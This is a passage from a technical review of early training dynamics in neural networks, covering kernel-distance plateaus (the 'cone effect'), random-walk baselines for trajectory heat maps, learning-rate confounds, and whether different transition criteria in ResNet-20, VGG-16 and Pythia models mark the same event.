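According to the earlier two-phase hypothesis, training becomes approximately lazy after the early phase, with an almost fixed kernel. Zhou and colleagues tested this by comparing kernels over gaps of several lengths. The distance would be near zero at every gap if the kernel were fixed, but would grow with the gap if the kernel kept moving away from its earlier states.

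They saw neither. The distance $S_{t,t+\Delta t}$ fell quickly to a low level, clearly above zero, and later in training its upper limit was the same for different gaps $\Delta t$. They then fixed a reference step $\tau$ at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 iterations and measured the distance from it as training went on. Each time, the distance rose and then stayed nearly constant. The arrow in the earlier example behaves in much the same way, since it keeps circling a fixed axis but never gets far from where it was.

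The height of the plateau determines the width of the cone. Suppose that the kernel always stays at an angle $\alpha$ from some axis and that its sideways displacements at distant times are perpendicular, as random directions in a high-dimensional space nearly are. The cosine between two distant states is then $\cos^2\alpha$, so

$$S_{\text{plateau}}=1-\cos^2\alpha=\sin^2\alpha.$$

A plateau of 0.1, for example, would mean an angle of about 18 degrees.

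Once the kernel stays within a narrow cone, its distance from any fixed matrix, including its own state at iteration 0, is nearly constant. A plateau alone therefore does not show that the reference state lies inside the cone. The distance from an early reference would also level off, but at a higher value, so evidence for a transition has to come from comparing the plateau heights for early and late references. The four references all come from the later period, but the heat map of all pairs includes early states and shows larger distances from them.

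### Switching to linear training

Zhou and colleagues trained networks normally until iteration $t$ and then trained only the linear approximation until iteration 10,000. Final test accuracy generally rose with $t$, especially beyond $t=2{,}000$, so ordinary training in the later phase was still producing improvements that linear training could not. If that phase were lazy, replacing the network with its linear approximation would have made almost no difference.

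This is good evidence against a lazy phase that begins at iteration 2,000, but it doesn't extend far into the run. With batches of 128, iteration 10,000 falls in epoch 26. Fort and colleagues had already seen the full network keep its advantage until at least epoch 30 at the normal learning rate, so Zhou and colleagues would need later switches to show that it lasts longer. (Stopping early does have one benefit, which is that the learning-rate cut at epoch 80 can't have caused the rise in accuracy.)

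The paper describes the extra accuracy as an advantage of the cone effect, but its experiment shows only that letting the kernel change helps. The experiment compares ordinary training with linear training, and both groups of networks stay inside any cone there is. Testing whether confinement to the cone also helps would require a third group of networks whose kernels could change but did not stay within it.

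Singh and colleagues ran a different switching experiment that supports the idea of a restricted later phase. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and, from a chosen epoch, froze everything except the 1,376 parameters in its normalisation layers, about 0.5% of the total. Freezing from epoch 0 gave a test accuracy of 54.8%, compared with 91.2% for the full network. Freezing from about epoch 40 came within 2 percentage points of the full network, and from about epoch 80 within 1. Late training apparently needs very few adjustable parameters, although it need not be linear.

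### The counterexample

The cone effect doesn't occur in every network, as Zhou and colleagues say in their workshop paper of March 2025. They include a network, not named in the text, whose kernel kept changing throughout training, with no clear second phase. Their longer paper, from May, doesn't mention this case. The only limitations it lists are the lack of a theory and the focus on image classification.

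The omission matters because the longer paper reports only two architectures on one dataset, and a counterexample with known settings could show what the effect depends on. The vision transformer in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* departs from the cone effect in the opposite direction. Its kernel almost stopped changing on the experiment's ten examples, which looks much more like lazy training.

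### A random walk looks like a transition

A heat map showing fast early change and slow later change is convincing evidence of a transition only if a process without a transition would produce a different map. The simplest process without a transition is a random walk, and Singh and colleagues worked out its trajectory map.

Let each of $p$ parameters start at zero and receive independent noise of size $\eta$ at every step. After $i$ steps, the squared length of $\theta_i$ is about $pi\eta^2$. A later state $\theta_j$ is $\theta_i$ plus noise unrelated to it, so the inner product of the two is also about $pi\eta^2$. The cosine is therefore

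$$\frac{pi\eta^2}{\sqrt{pi\eta^2}\,\sqrt{pj\eta^2}}=\sqrt{\frac ij}.$$

Over a fixed gap of 100 steps, the dissimilarity falls steeply:

| From step | To step | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.29 |
| 300 | 400 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 1,000 | 0.05 |

The walk follows the same rule at step 900 as at step 10, but its heat map changes quickly in one corner and slowly in the interior, and a reader might date a transition to the border between them. The cosine depends only on the ratio of $i$ to $j$, so walks of a thousand and a million steps produce the same picture, and the apparent border moves with the length of the run. Power laws create the same problem in plots of kernel speed.

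Starting away from the origin, as real networks do, changes this result little. If the initial weight vector has the length of a random walk of $m$ steps, the cosine becomes $\sqrt{(m+i)/(m+j)}$, which is the same curve with its first $m$ steps removed.

The formula also applies to kernel distance if the kernel's entries follow a random walk, so the heat map of kernel distances is weak evidence for a transition by itself. The plateau is better evidence, because an unrestricted walk doesn't have one. The walk's dissimilarity from its state at step 2,000 would be 0.29 at step 4,000 and 0.55 at step 10,000, and it would keep rising towards 1.

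### A random walk in a bowl

A walk with a pull towards one point does have a plateau. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed the rule

$$x_t=(1-a)\,x_{t-1}+\xi_t,$$

where $\xi_t$ is random noise with a typical length of 1 and $a$ is the strength of the pull. It describes a noisy descent in a bowl-shaped loss whose lowest point is at zero. A walk that starts there first spreads out like an unrestricted one. After roughly $1/(a(2-a))$ steps, the pull balances the spreading, and in a high-dimensional space the walk then wanders indefinitely at a distance of about

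$$r=\frac{1}{\sqrt{a(2-a)}}$$

from the lowest point. With $a=0.001$, this takes about 500 steps and the distance is about 22. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein describe "two distinct phases", although the rule and the noise stay the same throughout.

To turn this into a cone, put the bottom of the bowl at a distance $R$ from the origin. Once the walk has settled, the dissimilarity between two states $g$ steps apart is about

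$$\frac{r^2}{R^2+r^2}\,\big(1-(1-a)^g\big).$$

For $R=3r$ and $a=0.001$, it is 0.010 after 100 steps, 0.063 after 1,000, 0.086 after 2,000 and 0.099 after 5,000. It rises from any reference and levels off at 0.1. From the origin, the walk appears to stay within a cone with an angle of 18 degrees. If the walk starts far from the bottom of the bowl, it also moves fast at first before it settles.

Noise around a fixed solution could therefore produce both the fast early change and the later plateau, but not the rise in accuracy in the switching experiment, because a network that only jitters learns nothing new. The kernel in these runs probably undergoes both a slow, useful change and a larger jitter. If so, the plateau mostly reflects the jitter, and the useful change may not stay within a cone.

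The chaos effect is harder to explain with a single bowl. If twins in the bowl receive the same noise, the noise cancels in the difference between them, and each step multiplies that difference by $1-a$. The twins would always draw together, however early the disturbance came, and no barrier would separate them because a bowl has none. Barriers that appear only after early disturbances require a loss with several valleys and a stage at which the run has not yet settled into one of them.

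### Real training paths

Training also has more direction than a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 150,000 steps and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the weights vary most. They proved that in an unrestricted random walk, component $k$ accounts for a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of the variation, which is 61% for the first and 15% for the second. The network's components followed this distribution, except that the first was larger, particularly at the end of training. A random walk with a steady drift produces the same pattern. Singh and colleagues also found that the weights of their ResNet-50 stayed more closely aligned than those of a random walk.

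The same analysis shows that a pure random walk, plotted along its principal components, traces smooth, regular curves that look like the result of an orderly process. Zhou and colleagues also illustrate the cone effect with a plot of the kernel's changing position, in which the later states form a visible cone. Their distance measurements deserve more weight than this plot, because a two-dimensional plot of a high-dimensional path can look orderly by accident.

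*The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks* (Singh, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that the large-scale direction of the training path is largely settled by the end of an initial phase, in both vision and language tasks. This agrees with the two-phase picture, but the direction of a random walk also changes less and less, so the useful comparison is with a random walk that has the same step sizes.

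### The learning rate, the window and the reference

Step sizes matter because a change in the learning rate can create a block in a trajectory map. For a random walk whose step size follows the learning rate, Singh and colleagues derive a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{H_i}{H_j}},\qquad H_t=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\eta_s^2.$$

After a tenfold cut in the learning rate, each step adds only a hundredth as much to $H$. On the schedule that Zhou and colleagues used, such a walk would have a dissimilarity of 0.29 between epochs 40 and 80, but 0.0025 between epochs 80 and 120. The map would have a sharp edge at epoch 80 caused entirely by the schedule.

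Singh and colleagues found edges like this in real runs. In the map for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, new blocks began at epochs 30 and 60, when they cut the learning rate. In maps of the Pythia language models, a small square in the corner coincided with warm-up.

The inflection points come long before the first cut, so this objection doesn't apply to them. The initial learning rate is more likely to affect them. Zhou and colleagues started at 0.1 and mention no warm-up, and Kwok and colleagues found that a longer warm-up makes early training more stable. A different initial rate or a warm-up might therefore move the inflection point to another iteration.

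The choice of reference point can also change the result. Singh and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with different amounts of weight decay and averaged the cosine over all pairs of checkpoints. With the strongest decay, the average was 0.731 for directions measured from the origin, which suggests a path that turned a good deal, and 0.985 for directions measured from the starting weights, which suggests an almost straight path.

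Parameter dissimilarity also depends on network width. In Pythia, the average cosine rose from 0.650 in the 14-million-parameter model to 0.815 in the 12-billion-parameter model. According to Singh and colleagues, this is because the initial weights in a layer of width $n$ have a typical size of $1/\sqrt n$, but training can change each weight by only about $1/n$ without destabilizing the activations. The change is smaller than the initial weight by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, so the cosine with the starting weights approaches 1 as the network widens, even when the network learns new features. A low $C$ in a large model is therefore not evidence that the model has stopped learning.

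### Controls for the cone and chaos effects

The learning-rate cuts provide an easy test of whether the plateau comes from noise. Near the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, noise keeps the weights at a squared distance from the minimum that is roughly proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut should lower the plateau about tenfold. Zhou and colleagues could check this by comparing the plateaus before and after epoch 80. If the plateau barely changed, noise would be a poor explanation for it.

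Another test is to average the weights over many iterations before computing the kernel, which removes jitter but leaves slow change. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein show that averaging starts to help only when it covers many times the number of steps a walk needs to reach its settled distance, so averaging over a few hundred iterations may do very little.

The best remedy for the early slowdown is a window that grows with time. An unrestricted random walk has the same dissimilarity, 0.29, between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 10,000 and 20,000. If a network's kernel distance between steps $t$ and $2t$ stayed level and then dropped, that would be evidence of a real change in how the network moves, because neither the gap nor the length of the run would explain the drop.

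Measuring the chaos effect requires undisturbed twins, disturbances of several clearly stated sizes, and equal training after each disturbance. Zhou and colleagues compare all their twins at the same values of $t_1$, so twins disturbed later have less time to separate. This can hardly matter for inflection points in roughly the first 4% of a run, provided that $t_1$ is late enough.

Computing and storage requirements limit how many of these controls are practical. A hundred checkpoints make 4,950 pairs. Measuring disagreement takes only one set of predictions per checkpoint, but measuring barriers requires the loss at several points between each pair. With nine points per pair, that is about 45,000 passes over the test set. For the chaos effect, every value of $t_0$ needs its own continuation of training. Twenty evenly spaced values would take as much computation as about ten extra full runs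 for each random seed. Even comparing weights takes substantial resources in large models. Singh and colleagues used only every fourth Pythia checkpoint because the full set would have required several terabytes.

### A similar effect in language models

Nobody can easily compute the eNTK of a large language model at every checkpoint, but it is possible to compare what the model predicts. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, did this for Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They computed the log-probability that each checkpoint gives to each of 10,000 texts:

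$$\ell=\big(\log p(x_1),\dots,\log p(x_N)\big).$$

They then subtracted the averages over texts and over models to get a vector $q$ for each model. The squared distance between two models' vectors, divided by $N$, is approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the models. They report the divergence in bits per byte of text.

To see how the models moved late in training, they started at step 120,000 and measured how the squared distance grew over the next 10,000 steps, for the weights and for the predictions. They fitted

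$$\lVert q_t-q_{t_0}\rVert^2\propto|t-t_0|^{c}.$$

A free random walk has $c=1$, and a path confined to a fixed region has $c$ near 0 at large gaps. The measured $c$ was between 0.83 and 1.1 for the weights but only 0.15 to 0.33 for the predictions, so the weights kept moving much like a random walk while the predictions stayed in a fairly narrow region. With an exponent of 0.2, a tenfold increase in the gap multiplies the squared distance by about 1.6, compared with 10 for a random walk.

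This is the closest thing to a cone effect in language models. To explain the sharp contrast between weights and predictions, Kishino and colleagues suggest that many different sets of weights give the same predictions, either because neurons can swap places or because moving in some directions in weight space hardly changes the output. The second reason seems more likely within a single run, where neurons have little opportunity to swap.

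Jitter could explain the small exponent here too. Suppose jitter contributes 1 unit to the squared distance between any two checkpoints, and slow wandering adds 0.07 units per 1,000 steps. The squared distance is then 1.07 at a gap of 1,000 steps and 1.70 at 10,000, about 1.6 times as large. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart at this stage, so the fit can't easily distinguish this combination from a power law. The exponent also rose with model size, from 0.15 in the smallest model to 0.33 in the largest, so the confinement may be weaker in bigger models.

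These exponents describe movement late in training, but a transition would have to appear as a change between early and late training. Kishino and colleagues report the divergence between neighbouring checkpoints in both periods. After warm-up, it was typically 0.05 to 0.1 bits per byte early in training and 0.01 to 0.05 later, and from step 10,000 it stayed within a narrow range for every model size. Models with 410 million parameters trained from different seeds differed by about 0.1 bits per byte at the end of training, so 1,000 steps early in training could change a model's predictions almost as much as a different seed would.

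The much larger values during warm-up are harder to interpret, because the learning rate was changing and the gaps between checkpoints were uneven. Kishino and colleagues also found apparent jumps in a two-dimensional map of the training paths, but these were less pronounced when they drew the map in three dimensions.

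## Whether the criteria mark the same moment

Most criteria place a transition early in training, but the reported times range from the first half-epoch to past the fortieth epoch. The studies also differ in their networks, training settings and measurements, so it is unclear whether the criteria all mark the same event. Zhou and colleagues treated two changes in ResNet-20 as signs of one event: the network lost its sensitivity to tiny disturbances over the same range of iterations that its kernel began to change more slowly.

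### The dates on one scale

Some studies report iterations and others epochs, so comparing them requires the batch size. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an epoch is about 391 iterations with batches of 128 and 782 with batches of 64. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) trained four networks with batches of 128 and a fifth, VGG-13, with batches of 64. Frankle and colleagues used 128 for both of their CIFAR-10 networks, and Kwok and colleagues used it for their main ResNet-20 runs. Zhou and colleagues don't state a batch size, but their workshop paper follows the settings of Frankle and colleagues and of one other study, so the table assumes 128.

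| Criterion | Network | Dataset | Reported date | Epochs | Share of run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny disturbances matter much less | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Step 125 | 0.3 | 0.5% | Kwok and colleagues |
| Tiny disturbances stop causing barriers | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Iterations 100–500 | 0.3–1.3 | 0.2–0.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Tiny disturbances stop causing barriers | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 2,500 | 6.4 | 4.0% | Zhou and colleagues |
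| Kernel slows down | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Iterations 100–500 | 0.3–1.3 | 0.2–0.8% | Zhou and colleagues |
| Kernel slows down | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Epochs 2–3 | 2–3 | 1.3–1.9% | Fort and colleagues |
| SGD noise stops causing barriers | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Epochs 2–5 | 2–5 | 1.3–3.1% | Fort and colleagues |
| SGD noise stops causing barriers | ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 2,000 | 5.1 | 3.2% | Frankle and colleagues |
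| SGD noise stops causing barriers | VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Iteration 1,000 | 2.6 | 1.6% | Frankle and colleagues |
| SGD noise stops causing barriers | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Epoch 18 | 18 | 20% | Frankle and colleagues |
| SGD noise stops causing barriers | Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Epoch 28 | 28 | 16% | Frankle and colleagues |
| Blur begins to cause lasting harm | All-CNN | CIFAR-10 | After 40–60 blurred epochs | 40–60 | 20–27% | Achille and colleagues |
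| Sharpness reaches $2/\eta$ | Small fully connected network | 5,000 CIFAR-10 images | Depends on $\eta$; may never happen | – | – | Cohen and colleagues |

The share for blur is out of the total of the blurred epochs and the 160 clean ones that followed. Shares also depend on how long the researchers chose to train. Step 125 is 0.5% of Kwok and colleagues' run, but would be 0.2% of a 160-epoch run.

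Two groups measured kernel distance in ResNet-20 on the same dataset with the same learning-rate schedule, yet one group's date for the change in the kernel is between 1.6 and 12 times as late as the other's. The spacing of the measurements may explain part of this difference. Fort and colleagues compared states 0.4 epochs apart, or about 156 iterations with batches of 128, so they could hardly have seen a change at iteration 100. If dates from the same criterion can differ this much between papers, a gap of a few-fold between two different criteria is weak evidence that they mark different events.

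### VGG-16 and ResNet-20 in opposite orders

In the instability analysis by Frankle and colleagues, VGG-16 became stable at iteration 1,000 and ResNet-20 at iteration 2,000. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite order, with ResNet-20 settling at iterations 100 to 500 and VGG-16 at iteration 2,500.

The difference between the two experiments is enough to explain the gap for ResNet-20. Frankle and colleagues gave their copies different SGD noise until the end of training, whereas Zhou and colleagues made one tiny change. A network should become stable to a single small disturbance before it becomes stable to thousands of noisy steps. Kwok and colleagues checked this in ResNet-20 by scaling a single disturbance to the size of one step's SGD noise. This disturbance caused barriers no higher than those caused by different noise for the rest of the run.

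The same reasoning makes the VGG-16 dates look inconsistent. If VGG-16 ends in the same valley after iteration 1,000 whatever noise it receives, a tiny change at iteration 2,000 shouldn't send it to another one. Some difference in settings or measurement is probably responsible, and there are at least three candidates:

- **Batch size.** If Zhou and colleagues trained VGG-16 with batches of 64, iteration 2,500 falls at epoch 3.2, close to the 2.6 epochs of the instability analysis.
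- **Threshold.** Frankle and colleagues ignored error barriers under 2%. Zhou and colleagues measured barriers in the test loss and give no cutoff, and loss can rise noticeably before many predictions change.
- **Time of comparison.** Frankle and colleagues compared finished networks, while Zhou and colleagues also compared networks partway through training. In a heavily pruned VGG-16 copied at iteration 1,000, Frankle and colleagues saw a barrier appear soon after copying and disappear by the end. An earlier comparison would have counted that network as unstable.

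The order of the two networks changes even within the instability analysis. After pruning, ResNet-20 (with 16.8% of its weights left) became stable at iteration 500 and VGG-16 (with only 1.5% left) at iteration 1,000, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found. So there is little reason to treat either order as a property of the two architectures. Running both procedures on both networks, with the same batch size and threshold, would probably settle the question.

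### The first ten epochs of ResNet-20

The most detailed timeline of this period comes from Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), who recorded basic measurements of ResNet-20 over its first 4,000 iterations and described three sub-phases. In roughly the first ten iterations, the gradients were very large, the weights moved quickly and many of them changed sign. From then until about iteration 500, accuracy and the size of the weights grew fast, while the gradients shrank to a minimum near iteration 200 and then rose to a steady level. After that, the weights and accuracy kept changing in the same directions but more and more slowly. Test accuracy was 55% after one epoch and nearly 80% at iteration 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training.

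The sub-phases describe the curves. To find out what the network had gained by iteration 500, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos used the same kind of pruning as the instability study and reset the remaining weights to their values at iteration $k$. With 16.8% of its weights left, the network matched the full one if $k$ was at least 500. Raising $k$ above 2,000 brought essentially no further benefit.

They then altered the weights at iteration $k$ before training the pruned network again:

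- **Signs and sizes.** The signs from iteration 500 combined with the initial sizes were no better than the initial weights. The sizes from iteration 500 combined with the initial signs recovered part of the benefit. By iteration 2,000 the signs mattered too, although only 9% of them had changed since iteration 500.
- **Order.** Shuffling the weights within each layer removed the benefit completely, so the overall distribution of the weights doesn't explain it.
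- **Noise.** At iteration 500, performance fell to that of the initial weights once the added noise reached 0.5 to 1 times the spread of those weights. At iteration 2,000, the network tolerated noise as large as that spread.

The noise result shows how much the date of a transition depends on the outcome researchers test. Kwok and colleagues could still produce a barrier halfway through training with a disturbance of about 10% of the initial weights' size. The pruned network at iteration 2,000 withstood roughly ten times as much because it was tested on whether it still trained to good accuracy, not on whether it reached the same valley.

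Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also tried to reach the same state by other kinds of training. Forty epochs of predicting how far each picture had been rotated, with no class labels, worked about as well as 1.25 epochs of normal training. Training on random labels didn't work. Forty epochs on blurred pictures with correct labels did, even though 40 to 60 epochs of the same blur began to cause lasting harm in the critical-period experiments. A network can therefore pass one test of having finished its early phase while learning something that will later make it do worse on another.

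### Gaps that come from different concepts

Achille and colleagues found that training on blurred images for 40 epochs did the most harm if it began near epoch 30. ResNet-20 becomes stable to SGD noise about 25 epochs earlier. The networks and schedules differ, but those differences probably don't explain so large a gap. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos also note that critical periods extend well beyond the timescale they studied.

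The two findings are compatible because different SGD noise leaves the loss surface the same on average, whereas blurring the images replaces it with another surface, whose valleys may lie elsewhere. A network that has settled into a valley of the first surface may therefore not be in a valley of the second. A stable network also still has a lot to learn. At iteration 2,000, ResNet-20's test error was about 25%, against a final 8.3%, and its weights were closer to their starting values than to their final ones, according to Frankle and colleagues.

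Other definitions also give long early phases. *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance* (2025) collects several from earlier studies. On CIFAR data, the period in which regularisation (such as weight decay) matters lasts 25 to 100 epochs, and a score for ranking training examples has a window of 10 to 20 epochs. For language models, it lists a "parameter bifurcation period" lasting 30–50% of training. These definitions need not give the same date, since each concerns a different intervention or use.

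Sharpness is the clearest case of a conceptual difference, because the step at which it crosses $2/\eta$ depends on the learning rate, and an ordinary SGD run may have no such step. Even the direction of the crossing varies. Fort and colleagues tracked sharpness alongside their other measurements in several networks, and there it started above $2/\eta$ and fell. They linked the crossing to the end of the early phase, on the view that the steps had become small enough to keep the network in its valley. Cohen and colleagues' networks approached the same limit from below. (The exact date in the first case means little, because those runs used momentum or Adam, for which $2/\eta$ isn't the right limit.)

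### Several measures in one run

Measuring several criteria in the same run removes differences in settings. Fort and colleagues did this and found a strong correlation between the error barrier and kernel velocity over the early epochs. But any two quantities that start high and fall will correlate. For example, $e^{-t}$ and $e^{-t/2}$, measured at every epoch $t$ from 0 to 10, have a correlation of 0.96, although the second takes twice as long to fall.

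Frankle and colleagues report less agreement between the criteria in an appendix to their instability analysis. In ordinary ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between the finished copies' weights shrank steadily with the logarithm of the copying step, with no visible change when the barrier disappeared. The number of images on which the copies disagreed was also unrelated to the barrier.

In pruned networks, the measures did change together. Copies of a pruned ResNet-20 made before training disagreed on about 1,100 test images, half the maximum that their error rates allowed. Copies made once the network was stable disagreed on about 350, or 21% of their maximum.

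Fort and colleagues, however, found that copies of an ordinary ResNet-20 disagreed less when they made the copies later. The two results are hard to reconcile, since both came from the same network and dataset, with nearly the same schedule. Until someone explains the difference, the case for a single event is stronger in pruned networks than in ordinary ones.

Language models give more reason for caution, since weight distance and barriers were hardly related in the ones that Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned. For pretraining, the public Pythia checkpoints allow a rougher comparison, because several groups have analysed the same family of models. Song and colleagues found a change in the paths that documents take through the layers of the 1.4-billion-parameter model between steps 256 and 512. Bayazit and colleagues found a change in the activations of the 1-billion-parameter model between about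 steps 60 and 1,900. These ranges overlap, but the second is wide enough to overlap with almost any early date. The learning rate was also still warming up between steps 256 and 512. Arnold and colleagues, who compared the text that Pythia models produce, found one peak at the start of training and another near step 80,000, which is more than halfway through the run and far later than the other two changes.

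### Three explanations for agreement

Where dates agree, the criteria may be detecting one event, such as the network settling into a valley. In that case, a network that has already been through the event should show none of the signs of early training. Kwok and colleagues' pretrained ResNet-50 tolerated small disturbances from the first step of fine-tuning, so measuring its kernel velocity over the same run would test this. If the kernel changed slowly from the start, that would support a single event. If it changed fast for two or three epochs while the barriers stayed at zero, the two criteria would be detecting different things.

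A second possibility is that the measures change together because of something outside the network's own development. When the learning rate or the gradient changes, the size of every step changes, and many measures respond at once. Learning-rate warm-up is a plausible cause in Kwok and colleagues' runs, where step 125 came a quarter of the way through the warm-up. Warm-up can't explain the timing that Frankle and colleagues give for ResNet-20, because that network trained without it, at a constant rate of 0.1, until long after iteration 2,000. A falling gradient is also unlikely to explain that timing if the gradients had levelled off by iteration 500, as they did in the timeline by Frankle, Schwab and Morcos.

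Warm-up can still greatly change when a criterion is met. Frankle and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 with a warm-up of 30,000 iterations, almost half the run. The network was stable from the start instead of from iteration 1,000, at the same peak learning rate and with the same share of weights left after pruning. A fuller experiment would train ResNet-20 with warm-ups of 0, 500 and 5,000 iterations and record when each run meets each criterion, to show which of these times depend on warm-up.

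If all the dates moved together, though, the result would fit either explanation, because a longer warm-up also delays learning and so could postpone a real event. Raising the learning rate afterwards would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could train at a low rate until the kernel had slowed and barriers no longer formed between copies, then raise the rate to 0.1, make new copies and repeat the measurements. If the kernel sped up and barriers returned, the low rate had been producing the apparent stability; if neither happened, the network itself had changed.

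The third explanation is that the dates agree by coincidence, partly because the measurements are coarse. If two unrelated dates each fall at random, on a logarithmic scale, between iteration 100 and the end of epoch 10, they will be within a factor of three of each other about half the time. Since repeated measurements of the same criterion can differ by more than a factor of three, much of the agreement in the table is no better than chance would produce.

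To test whether the criteria coincide only by chance, researchers could train 30 ResNet-20s with the same settings but different random seeds, measure each criterion every 20 iterations or so, and date it by a rule chosen in advance. If the criteria detect one event, a network whose barrier disappears early should also have an early kernel slowdown. The test needs a control, such as the iteration at which accuracy reaches 60%, because a network that learns quickly may be early on every criterion. Measuring the barriers would take the most compute. Even with only 20 copying points in the first ten epochs and two copies at each, every seed would need nearly 40 full training runs, or about 1,200 in total. That is feasible for a network with 270,000 parameters, but not for a large language model.
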